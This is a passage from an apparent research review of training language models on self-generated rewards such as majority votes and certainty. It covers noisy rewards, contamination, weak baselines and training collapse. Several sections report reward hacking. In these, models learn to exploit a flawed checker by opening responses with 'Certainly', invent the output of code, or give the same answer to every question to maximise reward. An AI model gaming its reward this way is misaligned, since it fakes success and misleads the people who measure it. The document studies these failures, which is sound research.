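| Flips by length, 30% | 31.4% | 0.0420 | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| Vote of one random response | 18.9% | 0.0063 | 0.961 |
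| Reward model | not applicable | 0.0543 | 0.982 |
| Intuitor (self-certainty) | not applicable | 0.0485 | 0.902 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | 0.0142 | −0.415 |

Flipping up to 30% of the rewards at random left the update's direction intact, although the data at 30% were too noisy for a confidence interval. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards based on length, the cosine between the update and the gold update fell to 0.287, an angle of about 73°. At 30%, the update pointed slightly away from the gold update. Both tests had nearly the same number of errors, so the difference must come from which rewards were flipped.

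Intuitor and the reward model fall short because they reward the same kind of response on every question. Majority voting makes mistakes only where the majority answer is wrong, and wrong answers to different problems usually have little to do with each other.

Intuitor's agreement with gold varied widely between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, its cosine with gold was only 0.536, but it rose to 0.959 after Wilson and colleagues removed the effect of response length. Removing this effect lowered the cosine on the two Llama models, to 0.79 and 0.76. Rewarding certainty can therefore partly reward length, and how this affects agreement with gold depends on the model.

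How far an update strays from the gold update depends on how coherent the errors are, how large they are (as the formula shows), and how much of the gold update remains. The reward model has the most coherent errors in the table, but its cosine is still 0.982.

These measurements concern single updates, but Egashira and colleagues tested similar ideas in complete training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can always check, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in one format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to use another.

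Rewarding wrong answers that fit a fixed rule did lasting damage. In one run, the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start its responses with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving early because nearly every response earned the reward. In another run, the word was "python". The model began to write code and make up the code's output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

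Collapse occurred even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. Measuring the checker's errors at the start of training can therefore miss those that a model later learns to exploit. Certainty rewards are open to the same kind of exploitation, although Egashira and colleagues did not test self-generated rewards.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more serious harm from wrong labels. On three benchmarks, models trained on noisy data kept scoring below a model trained on clean data, and on AIME they showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. Five variants of GRPO did not reduce the harm. Unlike random flips, a wrong answer key misgrades every correct response to its question. The runs were also much longer than the 26-step runs by Wilson and colleagues.

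### Why accuracy can pass the starting vote

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were correct on 332 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, or 66.4%. If each problem were independent and its majority answer never changed, training could make every response match the starting vote but could not raise accuracy above that level. To reach 85.2%, the number of problems where the majority answer became correct had to exceed the number where it became wrong by 94.

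Zuo and colleagues attribute the improvement to their method's repeated votes, since a better model produces better labels. But a new vote can correct a label only if something else has already made the correct answer more common. The batch explanation accounts for that earlier change. The wrong labels largely cancel, and what the model learns from the other problems makes correct answers more likely on some of the 168. Once a correct answer becomes more common than the wrong one, the next vote rewards it.

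Wilson and colleagues observed such repairs on problems that the model had not trained on. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500 before and after 20 steps of training on majority votes. Resampling alone can change some majority answers, so they estimated this effect by comparing two halves of the trained model's responses.

| Change in the majority answer | After training | From resampling alone |
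|---|---|---|
| Wrong to correct | 13 of 66 (19.7%) | 4 of 55 (7.3%) |
| Correct to wrong | 3 of 68 (4.4%) | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

The model corrected wrong majority answers almost three times as often as expected by chance. Three of the 134 problems were identical or very similar to training problems, and leaving them out made little difference.

Across all of MATH-500, however, maj@64 rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 18.8 in Zuo and colleagues' experiment. Zuo and colleagues used a different model and trained directly on the test problems, and part of their gain may have come from responses finishing within the token limit. The batch explanation shows how a model can surpass its starting vote, but no experiment has shown that it accounts for the whole 18.8 points.

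Sharpening also occurred in the same run. On the training questions, the gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, but stayed at 9 to 10 points in a matching run with gold rewards. Training on votes thus reinforced wrong majority answers on some questions and corrected them on others.

### Limits of the batch explanation

The comparison of updates leaves out questions on which every response has the same gold reward, although majority votes can still produce updates on them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, these were 92 of the 256 questions. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, and the angle between the two updates grew from about 22° to 28°.

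The training runs were also short and used only one model, from a family that sometimes improves even with rewards unrelated to correctness. At step 10, Wilson and colleagues found a large, unexplained drop in agreement between updates from different questions, even for gold updates. They did not analyse what happened after step 15, when the entropy of the model trained on votes rose sharply.

Small errors could add up over a longer run. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold updates. The combined error therefore grew slightly faster than if each step's error had pointed in a random direction. Nine steps are too few to show whether this continues, but the result is consistent with the decline that other researchers have seen in long runs.

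Training on gold labels also gave better final results. Wilson and colleagues ran each kind of training twice and tested the models on the hardest problems after 10 steps. Gold labels gave a maj@64 of 59.0%, compared with 54.1% for votes, although pass@64 was nearly the same at 85.5% and 86.2%. Doubling the batch to 512 questions raised maj@64 for votes only to 54.5%, whereas a larger batch should have narrowed the gap if it came from errors that had not yet cancelled. Something other than the direction of single updates must therefore contribute to the gap, and Wilson and colleagues have not identified it.

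## Whether the gains are real: control experiments

A model's benchmark score can rise because the model reasons better, but also because the grading program can now find its answers, its responses now fit within the token limit, or it recalls more of the solutions it saw in pretraining. One way to tell these causes apart is to repeat the training with a reward that contains no information about correctness and measure how much of the gain remains.

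### Random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on each of five rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
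| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, they kept only the training questions on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that answer. They suggest that this still helped because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and because a response had to state a readable answer to earn the reward.

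Majority voting gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards. The effects of the two rewards may not simply add up, so the 5.7 points may not be exactly what voting contributed. But without the random run, researchers would have credited the whole gain to voting. On AIME 2024, the random, incorrect and format rewards each added about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for ground-truth labels.

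Other model families behaved differently. Two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with gold labels, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with gold labels or majority votes. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often produced no gain on the others, although they did not tune its settings for each model.

### How random rewards can raise a score

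Random rewards favour no response, so the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far one set of responses can move each token's probability. Their software made eight updates from each set, with a limit of 20% in either direction. When a probability moves past the limit, the clipped updates on average push it back towards the permitted range.

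This push favours tokens that are already likely. If a token had a probability of 85% when the model sampled it, the upper limit is 102%, which it can't reach, so clipping never pushes it down. If a token had a probability of 2%, the upper limit is only 2.4%. Over many updates, likely tokens should become more likely. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards produced no meaningful gain on average, though some single runs improved by chance.

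Amplifying a model's existing behaviour helps only if that behaviour makes its answers more accurate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, predicting the output because it could not run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. OLMo2-7B and the Llama models had no such behaviour, and OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its responses but was more accurate without it.

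Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by making models they had not trained begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python". Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But code can't explain all of the gains. When they withheld the reward from responses containing code, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before.

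*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change the policy's entropy. It warns that a low-entropy policy can settle on poor solutions. It concludes that controlling entropy can stabilise training but can't replace an informative reward. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the main explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

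### Memorised test questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed instead that Qwen improved because its pretraining data contained the test questions. They showed models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
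| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that it had seen many of them. Qwen3 models showed similar signs of memorisation, which matters because much of the later work tests them on MATH-500.

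Memorisation alone doesn't explain why scores rise during training. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, made the Qwen base models much less accurate before this training. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with greedy decoding was already about as accurate as it later became through training. They think training on random rewards taught the model the format, which let it recall answers it had already memorised.

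To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers, which no model could have seen. Exact matches were too rare to use as a reward, so they rewarded answers by closeness. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 instead of 100 earns about 0.75. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300. Accuracy improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers gave small, unstable gains at best, which faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. Reversing the correct rewards quickly ruined the model.

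Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains from spurious rewards. But their new test also changed the task and the form of the reward, so it doesn't isolate contamination. They also didn't train on ordinary majority votes, which are often right. The experiment shows that training on noise can't teach a model this kind of arithmetic, but it leaves open whether self-generated rewards can.

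Some evidence counts against pure recall. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training data was uncontaminated because none of its datasets are listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But the model could still have seen leaked copies, and the test questions could be contaminated even if the training questions were not.

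*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But the paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

Both explanations could be true. If the pretraining data contained benchmark problems with Python solutions, as Wu and colleagues suspect, the model could have learned the answers along with the method. Leaked questions would also make majority votes unusually accurate, so success on those questions may not carry over to new ones.

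### Low starting scores

A gain depends as much on the starting score as on the final one. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training, by replacing its standard prompt with meaningless Latin placeholder text. Training with random rewards improved the score by slightly more.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers against official or standardised results. The seven included *Spurious Rewards* and three papers on confidence rewards. According to their article, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, most of the papers greatly understated what the models could do before reinforcement learning. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured correctly.

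Relative gains exaggerate the effect of a low baseline. TTRL's rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 is 27 points, or a relative gain of 212%. If a better prompt had brought the untrained model to 25%, the same final score would be a relative gain of only 61%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*No Free Lunch*, 2025) measured how much of a gain came from formatting. They trained models on the 7,500 MATH problems with three certainty rewards, using eight responses per problem and a small KL penalty. The table shows how many MATH-500 questions Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly at different stages of training on self-certainty.

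| Step | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The model gained 28 questions in the first 20 steps by the usual count, but it did not solve more problems. It merely stopped losing marks for its formatting. By step 40, it was solving 30 fewer problems than at the start, while its official score was still one question higher. (The paper gives 235 as the last total, but its own counts add up to 261.)

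An instruction-tuned model has less to gain from learning a format. The next table shows MATH-500 accuracy in percent with the same reward.

| Model | Before training | Step 20 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy, which is higher in base models. They averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in several proportions and trained the mixtures on self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved clearly, while the one with 20% barely did. A larger share of the instruction-tuned model probably also improves formatting, so the experiment doesn't show that entropy is the cause.

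They credit the continued gains of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to its knowledge of mathematics. But it started at only 26.5% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and reached 74.2% after 20 steps. A model that solves half of a set of competition problems can presumably do most school arithmetic, so something other than weak arithmetic must explain much of its low starting score.

### Length limits and transitional words

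Zhang and colleagues cut off responses to MATH-500 at 3,072 tokens. Before training on token entropy, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder for one problem, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, then kept checking it until the response was cut off. After 40 training steps, the model gave the same answer in a short response. After 80, it added the x terms incorrectly and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

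They connect this to 14 "transitional words", such as "wait" and "but", which are among the high-entropy tokens that certainty rewards discourage. With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of these words on MATH-500 fell by more than a third in Qwen3-1.7B over 80 steps and by more than half in Qwen2.5-3B. Using fewer of them can help a model finish in time at first, but later it can stop the model from finding its mistakes.

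Results under a looser limit support this account. After 80 steps of training on token entropy, Qwen3-4B had gained 20 points on MATH-500 but lost 19 on AIME 2025, where it could write up to 20,480 tokens. AIME problems are also harder, so the length limit may not explain the whole difference, but the MATH-500 score alone would have been misleading.

Zhang and colleagues classify both Qwen3 models as base models. Qwen3-4B's starting score of 50% on AIME 2025 and the smaller model's long self-checking suggest that both had already received further training. If so, certainty rewards can also raise the scores of such models when the token limit is tight, and the evidence for a contrast between base and instruction-tuned models comes mainly from the Qwen2.5-3B pair.

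### New ability or better selection

Even a gain in correct answers may only mean that a model now selects better among answers it could already produce. The pass@k test checks for this by comparing pass@k before and after training. If a model solves a question with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves each of two questions 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. Training then makes it always right on one question and always wrong on the other. Its pass@1 rises to 50%, but its pass@64 falls to 50%. The model is now more useful for a single attempt but can no longer solve one of the questions.

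A model that guesses at random 16 times on a four-option question has a 99% chance of choosing the right answer at least once, so pass@16 means little on GPQA, where every question has four options. A rise in pass@k also doesn't prove that training added a new ability, since the starting model might have solved the question once in a thousand attempts.

Models trained on their own rewards have mostly shown no new ability on this test. Jin and colleagues found that training on code with certainty as the reward lowered pass@32 on AIME 2024. In Lin and colleagues' majority-vote runs, models learned to solve hardly any questions they couldn't solve before.

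Training on gold labels often fails the test too. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which found that such training raised pass@1 in mathematics and programming without improving accuracy over many attempts. On the random arithmetic problems, however, Wu and colleagues found that training with correct rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperform the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not outperform its own starting model's best of 16, even with correct rewards.

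### Evidence that some gains are real

The strongest evidence against these criticisms comes from models that random rewards do not improve. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with majority votes but not with random, incorrect or format rewards, so clipping and formatting are unlikely to explain its gain. It also improved on MATH-500 with TTRL, and Wu and colleagues found little sign that the related base model had memorised that test. Wilson and colleagues' finding that vote and gold updates point in nearly the same direction also held for two Llama models.

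Gains in models already trained to reason are harder to attribute to formatting. One such model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, gained 17.5 points on AIME 2024 with TTRL, but Shao and colleagues saw almost no improvement in Qwen models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Gold labels did not help those Qwen models either, so the result isn't evidence against self-generated rewards in particular.

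The evidence from new problems is weaker. AIME 2025 came out after all the models that Shao and colleagues tested. Every reward except gold labels changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one problem. The Countdown puzzles that He and colleagues used are a better test, because a model is unlikely to have memorised particular combinations of numbers. Self-verification raised accuracy on these puzzles, but their answers are easy to check.

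### Controls for a convincing study

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. This advice and the other results suggest the following checks.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Several prompts, worked examples and a generous token limit for the untrained model | A starting score that is too low |
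| Separate counts of correct answers and correctly formatted ones | Gains from formatting |
| Training runs with random and format-only rewards | Gains from the algorithm or the answer format |
| A gold-label run on the same questions | How much the self-generated reward leaves unlearned |
| A model family that random rewards do not improve | Effects peculiar to Qwen |
| Problems newer than the model, or generated by a program | Memorised answers |
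| pass@k and maj@k before and after training | Better selection without new ability |
| Repeated runs with a stopping point fixed in advance | Lucky runs and selected peaks |

Several 2026 studies meet some of these standards. Wilson and colleagues trained their vote and gold runs on the same questions as each other at every step, so only the reward differed, and they reported both maj@64 and pass@64. But they trained only one model, from the Qwen family, and tested it on MATH-500.

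Jin and colleagues compared certainty rewards with gold and random rewards and tested on programming problems, but all their models were Qwen models or built on one. A study by He and colleagues compared many self-generated rewards and varied the starting model's size, generation and stage of training. As a control for self-judgement, Shrivastava and colleagues included prompts with random labels.

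## Collapse under longer training

Even real gains from self-generated rewards may not last. In many longer runs, accuracy peaks and then falls sharply while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this collapse. It differs from a plateau, where accuracy merely stops improving.

Without gold labels, a developer can't see accuracy fall, but can look for other signs of collapse. The reward jumps towards its maximum, the KL divergence from the starting model rises steeply, and the answers to unrelated questions become alike. A rising reward isn't enough to identify collapse, because the reward also rises when training is going well.

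### One run from gain to decline

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued majority-vote training after performance peaked. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems from the DAPO collection, with 16 problems per step, 32 responses per problem and a small KL penalty. Their algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same problem. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC questions, which it had not trained on.

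At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did with gold labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the starting level and 75% of what training on gold labels eventually reached. Then it fell, while the gold-label run kept improving. The decline began before the model had finished its first pass through the problems, which takes about 1,090 steps, so repeating the same questions can't have caused it.

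The fall coincided with sudden jumps in the reward and the KL divergence. By step 1,200, the model gave the answer 1 to every question, surrounded by unrelated fragments of text. When asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. The text before the answer was almost random, so its entropy was high even though the final answers were all the same. Checking for low entropy can therefore miss a collapse.

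Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the maximum reward either by always answering correctly or by giving the same answer to every problem. They suspect that training ends in the second solution when it is easier to reach, which is more likely on hard problems. Their other runs fit this explanation. On 12,000 easier problems from the MATH dataset, votes matched gold labels at first, and the model collapsed only after more than two passes through the data, or about 1,500 steps. Qwen3-14B-Base was also stable on the MATH problems but collapsed on the DAPO problems.

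The first of two simple precautions tested was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, was enough to find a good stopping point. Stopping early keeps the accuracy gained before the collapse but doesn't produce further gains.

The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. Shafayat and colleagues chose these either by the starting model's accuracy or, without labels, by the size of its majorities. Neither set caused collapse in three passes, the same number of steps as one pass through all the problems, and accuracy came close to that from training with gold labels on the full set. The reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, so the model had little left to gain from becoming more consistent. They acknowledge that longer training could still cause collapse.

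Training on fixed votes from the starting model was also stable and about as accurate as training on fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues found that old votes soon produce worse updates, so fixing the votes may make training more stable but somewhat slower.

### Settings that delay collapse

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five rewards: majority votes, self-certainty, token entropy, trajectory log-probability and sequence probability. For each reward, they varied four settings, one at a time. The standard run used 64 problems per step, eight responses per problem, a temperature of 1.0 and no KL penalty, and one pass through the problems took about 270 steps. The table shows the results for majority votes.

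| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 | Label accuracy soon became unstable |
| Temperature of 1.2 | Stable for longer, but with a lower peak |
| 16 responses per problem | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 responses per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |
| A separate update for each problem in the batch | Collapse within 20 steps |
| KL penalty with β = 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later |

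Separate updates do so much damage because each one changes the policy, while the rewards still come from votes by the older policy. Extra responses make the vote a better estimate of the model's preferred answer, but according to He and colleagues, they also strengthen the push towards that answer, so the model becomes unanimous sooner.

When trained for longer with the most stable settings combined, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

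### Three patterns of failure

The five rewards failed in three ways. With majority votes and self-certainty, accuracy declined gradually and held up best over one pass. With sequence probability, responses became very short. With token entropy and trajectory log-probability, the model filled its responses with repeated text.

The formulas show why some rewards lead to shorter responses and others to repetition. Suppose a response has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.30, and the model adds 500 tokens of repetition, which it can predict almost perfectly, at −0.01 each. The repetition raises the average from −0.30 to −0.155, which increases a reward based on the average, but it lowers the total from −150 to −155, which reduces sequence probability.

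The rewards tend to produce these patterns, but not in every experiment. In Jin and colleagues' programming experiments, responses sometimes became much shorter even with rewards that average over tokens, and accuracy fell more with self-certainty than with the other certainty rewards.

### Why the number of questions matters

When He and colleagues varied the size of the training set, only runs with 512 problems or more collapsed. When they repeated three of the sizes with different random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and the runs on 512 always did. Training on 40 AMC questions was also stable, and accuracy improved on both AMC and AIME 2024. Even training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong did not cause collapse.

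When the training set is small, the model soon gives the same answer every time it sees a particular question. Each group of sampled answers becomes unanimous, so the updates stop. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Nearly every question ended up with a single answer of its own, and accuracy stayed high.

The sharpening theorem can't explain why larger sets behave differently, because it assumes that majority answers never change, and a model that answers 1 to every question must have changed most of its majority answers.

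Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on parameters that all questions share. In the simplest version, every question has two possible answers. The model's preference between them on question i, measured in log-odds, is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The term uᵢ affects only question i. The term v affects all questions with strength λ, like a general bias towards one answer. Training changes uᵢ only when question i comes up, so with N questions each uᵢ learns at a rate proportional to 1/N. But every question changes v, and how fast v can grow does not depend on N.

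With few questions, the model makes up its mind about each one before the shared bias becomes important. With many, the bias has time to grow until it overturns the answers to questions that leaned the other way. The critical number of questions is approximately

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F* / F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the random bias at the start. F is the speed at which a single question sharpens. For votes among three responses it is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the preferred answer. F(a) is the starting speed, and F* is the highest possible speed, which occurs at p = 79%.

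With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the critical number is about 900 questions if the model starts by giving its preferred answers 62% of the time, and about 8,000 if it starts at 73%. If it starts above 79%, a small shared bias shrinks and the simple model never collapses.

Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted the outcomes of individual runs no better than a rule that always predicted collapse. In a real network, learning to be consistent on one question can carry over to others, which gives some protection against collapse and makes the threshold hard to calculate.

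The theory also implies that sampling more responses per vote should, if anything, raise the critical number of questions, but in experiments by He and colleagues it made collapse happen earlier. Both could be true if sampling more responses speeds up training more than it changes the end result.

A shared bias would also stop errors from cancelling out, as they helpfully do early in training. Once the model starts giving the same wrong answer to many questions, the errors push its parameters in a common direction. The training runs by Wilson and colleagues were too short to test this.

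### Which models fail sooner

Training a model on reasoning beforehand can make it more stable. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on majority votes, its reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version improved for a while before it also collapsed. Ordinary instruction tuning did not protect Qwen2.5-1.5B. The instruction-tuned version's votes became unanimous about as early as the base model's.

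Very weak models may never improve. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen base models of four sizes. The table shows their accuracy on MATH-500 in percent.

| Parameters | Before training | Gold labels | Majority votes | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
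| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

Early in training, the smallest model often produced no correct response to a question, so the vote could only reward a wrong one. The model did better when Roy and colleagues trained it only on the two easiest levels of problems, and nearly collapsed when they included the fourth level.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model was stronger than its starting score of 3.8% suggests, since it already solved 55% of GSM8K problems. When trained with self-certainty as the reward, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points on MATH-500, but its GSM8K score fell from 73.3% to 26.6%.

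Using a larger model does not prevent collapse either. He et al. found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained further on mathematics lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter version. They suggest that larger models respond more strongly to wrong rewards. Perhaps a model needs some minimum ability before its votes are useful, and above that level larger models become unanimous sooner, but neither group tested this.

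The problem extends beyond Qwen and Llama models and beyond mathematics. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also studies collapse in Phi4-mini-instruct and on logic puzzles.

### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He and colleagues also use collapse to judge how suitable a model is for ordinary training with gold labels. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% in a run with majority votes. Reward accuracy gets this low only when nearly all responses to nearly every question agree on a wrong answer, since each then receives a reward of 1 instead of 0. If a model's confidence is a good guide to correctness, collapse should take longer, and the model should also be a better candidate for training with gold labels.

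In a test on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from gold-label training. The collapse step predicted this gain better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of a model's potential. To save time, the test used deliberately unstable settings, which barely changed the models' ranking. With these settings, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The test used an estimated 1.2 billion tokens, compared with an estimated 6.7 billion for training all seven on gold labels.

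The evidence is thin. Three of the seven models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted at least 112 steps, so the correlation could partly reflect a difference between these two groups. He et al. say the test needs no gold labels, but reward accuracy can't be calculated without them. A developer could instead wait for the majority-vote reward to reach 1, though this also happens when a model becomes consistently right.

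### Questions the model writes itself

Some methods also have the model write its own questions, which removes the need for a collection of problems. This is riskier because errors can enter through the questions as well as the labels.

*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 problems from MATH, without their answers. At each training step, the model wrote new problems in the style of earlier ones, answered each several times and trained on the majority answers. Filters removed problems that referred to pictures, were too long or too short, or were too similar to existing ones. They also removed problems on which too few or too many of the model's answers agreed.

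Over three rounds of training on self-written questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.6% to 52.6%. One round of training on 7,500 problems with gold labels brought it to 49.7%. The comparison favours self-written questions because they had three rounds, but the gain shows that the method worked for that long.

Without the filter on the size of the majority, accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps and ended at 11.6%. The model often reasoned correctly but then gave 0 as its final answer. Even with the filter, maj@16 did not keep rising from round to round, so Fang and colleagues found no sign that each round raised the accuracy that the next could reach.

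In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used no starting problems. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's responses to a question agree on its most common answer. The Solver then trains with its most common answers as the labels. Huang and colleagues reported a gain of 6.49 points in mathematics for Qwen3-4B-Base.

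In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated this procedure for ten rounds. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% to a peak of 49.1% in round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten. They used another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to examine a sample of 200 questions from each round. In round one, 76.5% of the sampled questions were valid, meaning they had a well-defined answer. In round five, only 39.5% were.

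R-Zero's filter made the problem worse. It keeps questions on which the Solver's answers partly agree, because these should be neither too easy nor too hard. But the answers can also differ because a question is ambiguous or contradictory. After filtering, only 27.6% of the questions in round five were valid.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions do harm by training two models on the same 766 valid questions plus 507 others, which were invalid for one model and repaired for the other. The model trained with the invalid questions ended at 46.5%, and the one trained with the repaired versions ended at 49.9%.

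The questions also became repetitive. In round five, three types made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but the Challenger could avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same problem.

The labels deteriorated too. By round ten, the Solver's majority answer was correct on only 2.1% of the questions that were still valid, so training on valid questions almost always rewarded a wrong answer.

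Li and colleagues designed a variant, R-Quest, in which the Solver first learns to recognise invalid questions and the Challenger loses reward for writing them. A frozen copy of the starting model checks for repetition. The table compares the two methods at round ten.

| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in mathematics | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| Valid questions | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
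| Correct majority answers on valid questions | 2.1% | 54.7% |

R-Quest reached its best score in the last round. But its Solver learned to recognise invalid questions from data labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, which also supplied answers to the valid ones. Every round reused some of these examples. When Li and colleagues removed the feedback on validity, training collapsed in the later rounds. R-Quest therefore shows that a little outside information can keep training stable, but not that a model can keep it stable alone.

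### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues call collapse inevitable. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a mathematical analysis of GRPO with majority votes, where shared parameters drive the model towards one answer for every question. But in the same analysis, collapse depends on how the reward is applied, and it disappears if training no longer updates the answer's tokens.

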